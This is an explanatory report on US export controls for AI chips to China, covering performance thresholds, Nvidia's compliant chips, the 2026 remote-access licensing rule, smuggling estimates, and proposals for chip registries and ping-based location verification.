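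Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, had a TPP of about 5,300. Within months Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, with about 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 at which Nvidia would have had to notify the bureau. On a chip the size of an H100, that gives a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the last row of the table would apply. Nvidia stayed under both thresholds by selling a large chip with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. Disabling circuits lowers a chip's density because they still count toward its area.

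An H20 has 15 percent of the TPP of an H100. But Nvidia gave it more memory than the standard H100 (96 gigabytes compared with 80) and higher memory bandwidth (4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35). Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rule limited memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip reads from its working memory.

It matters most when a trained model writes text. To produce each token, the chip has to read all of the parameters it is using from memory, and then it does only about two operations with each one. Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, answering a single user. For every token, an H20 needs

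(7 × 10^10 bytes) / (4.0 × 10^12 bytes per second) ≈ 17.5 milliseconds

to read the parameters and about 1 millisecond for the arithmetic. The H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them. The chip with 15 percent of the TPP is therefore nearly 20 percent faster at this job. The advantage shrinks when a company answers many users at once, because the chip can then reuse each parameter it has read, and with enough users the H100 pulls ahead.

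The bureau had designed TPP with training in mind, and it was a reasonable measure for that purpose. Reasoning models then made a model's abilities depend more on inference. They also made inference a larger part of training, because developers improve these models by having them attempt problems many thousands of times. The H20 became more valuable as a result, while its TPP stayed at 2,368. Nvidia had gamed the rule by keeping the chip's TPP low, but officials had also ignored another quantity that made the chip useful, which Nvidia left high.

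In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China for about a year by then. It reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter in which the restriction began.

### DeepSeek-V3 on permitted chips

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, the base model of DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s. According to the company's technical report, the main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster. At the H800's rated 16-bit speed, the cluster could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. By the usual formula, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 35 percent of the rated figure, which is respectable for a large run.

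To work around slow connections, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip for moving data and limited how many machines each token's calculations could involve. It also did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits. The company estimated that the chip time cost $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour per chip, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many commentators took the low cost as proof that the controls had failed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, disagreed, arguing that V3's cost was roughly what the existing trend of falling costs predicted and that the H800 had been legal to export until officials closed the gap in the rule. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so Amodei was not a neutral judge. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had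 said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

V3 is good evidence against the 2022 link-speed test because DeepSeek worked around the slower links with a few months of clever programming. V3 is much weaker evidence about the 2023 limits. At the same fraction of rated speed, 2,048 H20s would have needed about a year to train V3, and finishing in 54 days would have taken about 13,700 of them. The true penalty might be a little smaller because the H20's faster connections would reduce wasted time.

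It is also hard to tell how much the controls contributed to DeepSeek's efficiency. V3 saved the most compute by using only a small fraction of its parameters on each token, which would have been worth doing even with unlimited H100s.

### From the H20 to the H200

The government reversed itself on the H20 within months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold few.

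In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the United States. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but more memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. In a statement that Goel quotes in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, the Commerce Department traces the policy to a January 2026 rule. Under that rule, applicants who meet extra security requirements get case-by-case consideration instead of a presumption of denial.

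That rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. The MI325X, from Nvidia's American rival AMD, has a bandwidth of 6 terabytes per second and a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent under the limit. AMD had been selling the chip for more than a year, so officials must have set the TPP limit to fit it. The rule usefully covers memory bandwidth, and it also limits a product's total sales to China, measured in TPP, to half of its American sales. The earlier rules had rated chips individually and allowed unlimited sales of any chip below the threshold.

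The new limits changed the policy's purpose as well as its numbers. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security had endorsed a policy from Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible instead of trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Under that policy, the limit stays fixed while American chips improve. The new limits allow the H200 but restrict Nvidia's B200, which is from the generation after the H100 and has a TPP of about 36,000, so the policy is again to stay a generation ahead. In this respect, the new limits resemble the MTOPS limits of the 1990s, which rose as commercial computers improved.

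In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review.

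If all of these chips had arrived and run at the H200's rated speed, together they could have performed 10^26 operations, the American reporting threshold, in about 32 hours. Real speeds are lower, and no single company would have held all the chips.

Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived in China. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that several large approved orders still had the status "not shipped". Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, which implies that it had shipped some. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company had already said in August that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero. Counting licenses therefore overestimates how much computing power China gained.

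In the same month, the department tightened its rules on Chinese-designed chips made abroad. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Chinese companies that hired foreign manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung to make their chips had largely been able to judge for themselves whether a chip needed a license. Since 19 November, the manufacturer has needed American approval for any such chip above a performance threshold. The same rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, which the next section covers.

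### The AI Overwatch Act

The Commerce Department could make all of these changes, both tightening and loosening the limits, without a vote in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing such changes, and The Standard notes that the bill could make it harder for future administrations to loosen the limits. The bill's Senate sponsors are Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat.

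The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by a wide margin in 2026, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq. In July, Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as reported in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, by November the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres without endorsing the bill, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted the bill in the final text. It was not yet law at the start of December.

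The bill might leave officials further behind the market, as happened in the 1990s, when limits were set in MTOPS and Congress imposed a six-month wait on changes to the notification level. A similar delay would do less harm now if it applied only to loosening the limits, because closing the gaps that Nvidia found in 2022 and 2023 required tightening them.

### Gamed limits or limits that officials improved

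On one reading, the limits failed because chipmakers could design around them. Nvidia had a compliant chip, the A800, within weeks of the first rule and another, the H20, within months of the second. Officials took about a year to respond to the A800 and about eighteen months for the H20. Chinese companies kept the chips they had bought in the meantime, and DeepSeek trained its best-known model on such chips.

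The other reading is that each version of the rule restricted Chinese developers more than the last. The H800 had all of an H100's processing performance, while the H20 had 15 percent of it. The bureau closed the link-speed gap in 2023 and the memory gap in 2025. This reading seems better supported for training, at least up to the end of 2025, but the 2023 rule did little to limit inference. Neither reading explains the H200 decision, because the President was willing to change the limit, so nobody had to find a gap in the rules.

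Some critics hold that even a rule without gaps would backfire. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that he voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions and that foreign manufacturers responded by building them without American parts. He thinks chip controls are helping Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, in the same way. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged the risk that Chinese suppliers would replace American ones. But some of Huawei's growth came while the United States was approving H200 licenses, so American limits cannot fully explain it.

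Training the same model on H100s and H800s, with equally good software, would help decide between these accounts. If the H800s took only a few percent longer, the 2022 rule hardly hindered developers who used them. Chip rental prices would also help, since effective limits should make the same amount of computation more expensive in China than elsewhere.

The most informative measure of whether the limits work would be the ratio of the largest American training run to the largest Chinese one in each year since 2023. If they work, the ratio should grow as American data centres install more chips like the B200, unless Chinese developers make up the difference with smuggled or rented chips. The gap between the models' abilities is a less reliable measure, because a developer short of chips can still catch up by copying published methods or distilling a stronger model.

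The effect on Huawei when Washington blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 or H200 depends on whether orders or factory capacity limit Huawei's output. If Huawei has spare capacity, the blocked sales may bring it more customers. If its factories are already making all the chips they can, the loss of Nvidia's products raises Huawei's prices but does not immediately give China more chips.

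## Customer checks and licences for rented computing power

American limits on chip sales apply when somebody ships a chip, but a Chinese company that cannot buy an H100 may still be able to rent one. Its engineers send code and data over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, train the model on the chips there, and download the finished model without the chips ever leaving Malaysia.

For years the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that its rules did not cover rented computing power. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts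 Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

In October 2023 BIS required a license for advanced chips exported to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China. Renting computing power still seemed lawful. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of the best American AI chips (National Law Review, 2026).

When a chip is shipped through customs, a declaration identifies it and its recipient, but the invoice and logs from rented computing power stay with the provider. Since 2024, American officials have tried several ways to learn what those records contain, or to do without them.

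### Two proposals from 2024

In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to carry out know-your-customer checks, as banks do. Providers would have verified who each foreign customer was and who ultimately owned the account, and kept details such as addresses and means of payment. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who used their service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

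In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Both figures came from President Biden's executive order. BIS expected the rule to apply to at most about 15 companies.

Neither proposal would have covered a Malaysian company that bought American chips, put them in its own data centre and rented them to a Chinese developer. BIS had not finalized either one when Biden left office.

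### Country quotas

BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before the change of president. It limited how many advanced chips could go to most countries. Eighteen places, mostly close allies, faced few restrictions. Most others, including Malaysia and Singapore, each had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, about 1,700 H100s, needed no license.

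Officials can enforce a quota on the chips available for rent just by adding up shipments, without finding out who rents them. But a weather service and a front company for a Chinese developer then use up the quota at the same rate. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the quotas applied "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA 2025). The association was not neutral, since it represents American chip makers, which stood to lose sales, but it was right that a quota applies whatever the chips are used for.

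Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it, so nobody knows how well the quotas would have worked. At the same time, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned companies about supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese firms. It treated such training as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning therefore depended on what a model was for, which a cloud provider often cannot tell.

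The announcement also created doubt about whether Chinese companies needed a licence for chips they bought for their own data centres abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that BIS settled this only on 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that its 2023 licence requirement still applied to these companies' foreign subsidiaries. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

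### The November 2026 rule

BIS published an interim final rule on remote access on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule.

The new rule requires a company to get a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it has "knowledge" that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips those companies can use there. BIS reviews applications case by case.

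National Law Review worked out how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre that served local customers starts renting the same chips to a Chinese developer above the threshold, its operator needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing them. Operators that already provided a "significant" amount of computing to the listed companies have 90 days to obtain one. The rule does not define "significant", although A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP counts.

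Under American export rules, a seller's "knowledge" of a prohibited use includes awareness that one is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The new rule makes it harder for sellers to protect themselves by not asking questions. The seller must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

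Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to other countries unacceptable. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to a second article in National Law Review (2026), these reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The exemption does not cover the 12 million TPP threshold, which also applies to American companies' data centres abroad.

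The export rule does not cover chips in American data centres because they have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of H100s in Virginia without triggering it. The 2024 know-your-customer proposal would have complemented the rule by requiring the cloud provider to identify that customer.

### What 12 million TPP can train

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 750 H100s, just below the threshold, and runs them at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed. The cluster's rate is then

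750 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A full year gives 9.4 × 10^24, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would take a little over four months. Reaching the American figure of 10^26 would take almost eleven years.

A developer that did much of its training at 8 bits, as DeepSeek did, could get considerably more training out of the same rental without using more TPP.

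The threshold makes it impractical to train the largest models on one unlicensed rental, but still allows training of models that were close to the frontier in early 2025. It limits how much computing power a customer can rent without a licence, but not how long they can use it. Each year, better training methods will get more out of the same 750 chips, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. Commercial pressure will probably push it up instead, as it did with the MTOPS limits, because it takes fewer chips of each new generation to reach 12 million TPP.

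### What a cloud provider can see

A provider knows who signed the contract and who pays the bill. It also knows how many chips of each type the customer used and for how long, because it charges for them. It can use these figures to calculate an upper bound on the customer's training compute. It can also measure the electricity the chips draw and the volume of traffic between them.

A rental of 12 million TPP is hard to detect from its electricity use. It amounts to 758 H100s, which at 700 watts each draw about half a megawatt, or roughly one megawatt with servers and cooling. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such figures help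 officials find large data centres, but a rental of this size would not stand out in a large centre's total.

The provider usually cannot tell what a model is for. It may be able to distinguish training a model from running one to answer users' questions, because training makes many chips work in step with heavy traffic between them, while the work of answering questions rises and falls with demand. But training a model to answer customers' complaints can look the same from outside as training one to find software vulnerabilities. Customers can encrypt their data, and many would not rent from a provider that insisted on reading it.

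Under the rule's one notable exemption, no licence is needed if the data centre provides computing only for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use. WilmerHale quotes the rule as defining these systems as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products or content. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

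ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models. In January 2025 Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. If such a customer rents 5,000 chips to rank videos, the provider can see that the chips are busy and perhaps detect a change in traffic patterns. But it mostly has to trust the customer not to use any of them to help train a language model.

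### Splitting and intermediaries

A fixed threshold gives operators a reason to divide a large rental into smaller ones. Splitting got around the MTOPS limits and would have got around Biden's cluster test. The 2026 rule adds together "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites that operate as a single pooled resource. A digital link between the sites is enough, so an operator that shares work between 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Bangkok exceeds the threshold.

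The clause works less well when the sites belong to different companies. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator provides 11.1 million TPP, but in a year the 7,000 chips could perform nearly 9 × 10^25 operations at the same 40 percent utilisation. If the developer spread one training run over all ten sites, BIS could argue that they were linked, though each operator might not know about the other nine. If the developer generated training data at one site, ran experiments at another and served users from a third, the sites would share no workload. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, and the law firms' accounts mention no clause that adds up everything one customer rents. To calculate that total, BIS would have to collect customer lists from many operators and compare them.

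An older test covers some small data centres. BIS now reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as including chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50 percent of the total compute. A centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 700 to one Chinese developer is below 12 million TPP but fails this test.

A percentage test alone would be very generous to large operators. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia had told data centres earlier in November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A centre with 100,000 H100s could have complied and still rented 49,000 to Chinese customers, about 65 times what the new threshold allows without a licence.

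A Chinese developer can also get around the rule by having an intermediary sign the contract. The ownership checks are meant to catch subsidiaries and spin-offs, and the rule also covers computing provided "for" a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets "for" to include access for a customer from another country who trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in the training or supplies the company with models.

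The wording closes the gap in principle, but to comply, a server maker has to learn about the data centre, the data centre's customer and that customer's own client. Ryan Fedasiuk, of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Hindustan Times that compliance can be as simple as collecting basic customer information. That is probably right for ownership, which companies can look up in registers. It seems optimistic for a Singaporean firm's contract to train a model for somebody else, because the chip maker and the data centre may have no record of the contract.

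### Whether the department may license a service

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud computing. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale takes the department's support as a sign that the department thought it needed a new statute, and doubts whether the department has the authority for every part of the rule. Fedasiuk recalled that the department considered licensing computing power as early as the mid-2000s, but its lawyers decided it could not.

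The legal argument for the rule relies on a change in how the chips are used, which avoids having to license the rental service itself. Export rules already apply to a "transfer (in-country)", defined as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. BIS treats a switch to renting chips to Chinese companies above the threshold as a change in end use, even though the chips stay in place and keep the same owner. American rules have long restricted what buyers may do with sensitive goods after a sale.

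That argument is reasonably strong when an operator takes on a new Chinese customer, but weaker when the operator has rented to the same Chinese customer since its chips arrived, because the use of the chips has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licenses for such existing arrangements would lift.

BIS also maintains that the wide reading of "for an entity" has applied since 2023, and advises companies that broke the rule under that reading to report themselves. National Law Review openly mocks this claim, and there is good reason to doubt it. If renting most of a data centre to a Chinese company had been a violation all along, it is hard to see why BIS warned only about weapons and military intelligence in May 2025.

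A court may never settle the matter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions the department makes under it from the usual statutory procedure for challenging an agency. Operators also have a practical reason to comply. If they don't, BIS can restrict their access to future exports, and a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will lose customers.

### Data centres in South-East Asia

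Officials say the rule closes a gap that Chinese developers were already using. The BIS (2026) press release referred to "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" but named no company. Fedasiuk said the White House had stated in the autumn that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. Each rack of these servers holds 72 chips, and four racks exceed the new threshold.

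The best-documented investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which would have been illegal under the earlier rules too. Renting out chips that stayed in South-East Asia was apparently lawful, at least as everyone outside the Commerce Department then understood the rules.

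Estimates of the total are poor. Fedasiuk pointed out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. But Nvidia has said that many customers use Singapore only for invoicing and that it ships almost all of those products elsewhere. Patel's figure is more useful because it is for data-centre capacity. He said in January 2025 that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

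Beijing accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of interfering in China's trade with other countries. Fedasiuk thinks China cannot easily complain about losing foreign computing power, because it has insisted that its developers do not depend on it.

The 90-day period for existing arrangements ends on 17 February 2027. If operators apply, BIS will have its first systematic record of which Chinese companies rent American chips abroad and how many they rent, although the operators with the most to hide are the least likely to apply.

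## Chip registries and location verification

Rules on selling AI chips and on renting them out both depend on somebody knowing where the chips are. American officials don't know where many of the AI chips outside the United States are. Two proposals would help them find out. A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who holds them and where. Location verification is a technical or physical check that a chip is where its holder says it is.

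Together these amount to a land survey, which Scott discusses at length in *Seeing Like a State*. A cadastral map linked every plot in a district to the owner who owed the tax. Villagers didn't need one, because they already knew who worked which field and on what terms. The map served tax officials, and outsiders who wanted to buy land without relying on local informants. It recorded a plot's dimensions and its value as property, but left out other claims on the same ground, such as a neighbour's right to graze animals there after the harvest. It also began to go out of date as soon as the survey ended. Scott compares it to a still photograph of a river. Owners sold their land, died, or divided it among their children, and the register stayed accurate only if somebody reported each change.

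Chips are harder to track than fields because they can be moved. But nearly all of them are made in a handful of factories, so officials could register them during production instead of surveying them afterwards. Unlike a field, a chip can also respond to an electronic query.

### What outsiders can count

The best public count comes from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use its figures to ask how much computing power could escape an international agreement:

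| Frontier AI chips worldwide | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a named owning company | 15.7 million |
| Not traced, attributed to China | 1.12 million |
| Not traced, other owners | 3.36 million |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has identified (overlaps with the rows above) | about 3 million |

Outsiders can therefore name the owner of about 78 percent of the chips, but the building for only 15 percent. The second figure understates what a government could find, since Epoch AI looked only for facilities large and visible enough to confirm from public sources such as permits and satellite images. (The next section covers how small a data centre can be before it escapes that kind of search.)

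Knowing who owns a chip is useful even without its location, because a government can ask Microsoft or Meta where its chips are and expect an answer. Some of the 3.36 million chips with other owners are harder to locate. Small companies that Epoch AI knows about own part of this group, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

### Estimates of smuggling

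Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* repeats an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024, which would be 10 percent of China's training capacity, though high-end estimates reach 40 percent. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases had found diversion of "less than one half of one percent", which it called a drop in the bucket (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

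Part of this disagreement is about the denominator. About 100,000 chips is a trivial half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's world total, but it equals about 9 percent of the 1.12 million in the table's row for China. Court cases also cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have discovered.

One company may have moved that many chips by itself. The Chinese server maker Inspur, which the United States blacklisted in 2023, renamed its Californian subsidiary Aivres and kept the same offices and staff. *How Blacklisted Chinese Firm Gained Access To America's Latest AI Chip Tech* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports a New York Times investigation which found that at least $5.6 billion worth of AI chip technology reached China this way between April 2024 and February 2026. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, that is about 112,000 chips. The $5.6 billion figure comes from journalists'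 analysis of trade records and has not been tested in court.

The monitoring group C4ADS (2026) traced three routes that chips take into China, and the routes with the clearest paperwork account for very little of the money it could document. Between July 2025 and January 2026, it found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought inside larger contracts. Shipments through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia came to $13.4 million between 2022 and 2025. The third route runs through shell companies, and C4ADS mapped the ownership of one importer that had brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips.

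Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In New York a broker pleaded guilty in a case involving $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, and in August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300. The Taiwanese scheme used a trading firm on the list of approved buyers. On 1 October American authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

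Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation, but had stopped selling to it after someone blocked some inspections of its shipments. Huang has an obvious interest in blaming the length of the supply chain, but his description of it fits the court cases, in which the first sale was often lawful and the records ended there.

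### A record from factory to scrapyard

A registry would extend those records. No government runs a complete one, but the proposals fit together into a fairly clear procedure.

The manufacturer gives each working chip a unique number and stores a secret cryptographic key in it. Companies then combine the chip with memory, test it, and mount it in a server with its own serial number, often in several countries. Each company reports which numbers it received and which it sent on. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this stage manageable because there are few companies to watch. TSMC does nearly all the advanced packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory.

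When the server is sold abroad, the exporter records the buyer and the intended data centre. Each owner then has to report moves, repairs and resales. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. An entry stays open in the registry until somebody shows that the chip no longer works.

The record will probably be accurate up to a chip's first data centre and become less accurate after that, for much the same reason that land registers did. The people who know about a change aren't always the people who want it recorded. Repairs alone would produce many changes. While training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips, Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs in 54 days, an annual rate of about 6 percent of the chips. At that rate, 20.2 million registered chips would have about 1.2 million faults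 a year. Many of those chips would work again after a restart, but some would go to a repair shop, and an owner could report a working chip as broken and sell it.

Owners could also hide chips from a registry by falsely reporting them as scrapped. They had little reason to do this when a five-year-old chip was nearly worthless, but servers with Nvidia's older A100 chips have recently tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware.

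An accurate registry can also mislead officials about who controls a company. Aivres would have appeared under its own name at a Californian address, and officials would have needed a separate record to find out who controlled it.

### Timing a signed reply

Owners' reports need an independent check, and the method with the most support is ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message sent to see how long the reply takes. The check works like this:

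1. A trusted organization sets up servers, called landmarks, at known places around the world. It also holds a public key for each chip, which can confirm that a signature came from that chip's secret key.
2. A landmark sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
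5. The organization calculates the greatest distance the message could have covered, and compares the result with the location in the registry.

If t is the round-trip time and v the speed of the signal, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore gives

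d ≤ 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km

Cables bend, and network equipment and the chip itself add delay, so the real distance is normally much shorter. A radio link could bring the signal closer to the speed of light in a vacuum, which sets an absolute limit of 1,500 km.

A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore shows that the chip is not in mainland China or on Hainan, China's large southern island, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. The same reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out Guangzhou, which is only about 800 km away. The Chinese border is about 140 km from Hanoi, so a chip in Hanoi would have to reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a location in China. That is possible only if the landmark is close to the data centre and the connection is very direct. The number of landmarks a system needs therefore depends on how close its customers are to China.

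The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made an early case for the method. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* put the setup cost at under $1 million. Timing is much less precise than satellite navigation, but it is harder to fake. Someone near a receiver can imitate a satellite's signal, but nobody can make a distant chip's reply arrive early. A separate briefing with the same title, based partly on interviews with seven academics, puts the method's median error below 100 km.

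### What a fast reply proves

A fast, correctly signed reply proves that something holding the chip's key was near the landmark at that moment. A slow reply proves almost nothing, because the network may be congested or the owner may have delayed the message. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be broken, switched off or in a secure data centre with no internet connection.

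The check locates whatever holds the chip's key, so a smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small device in Malaysia to sign replies while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a chip by the physical quirks of its hardware, which nobody can copy as they could a key. In small tests, the method recognized the same chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. A less ambitious remedy is to make tampering visible, which works only if somebody eventually inspects the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that this is the right standard, as it is in nuclear inspections, because no hardware can resist every attack by a determined state.

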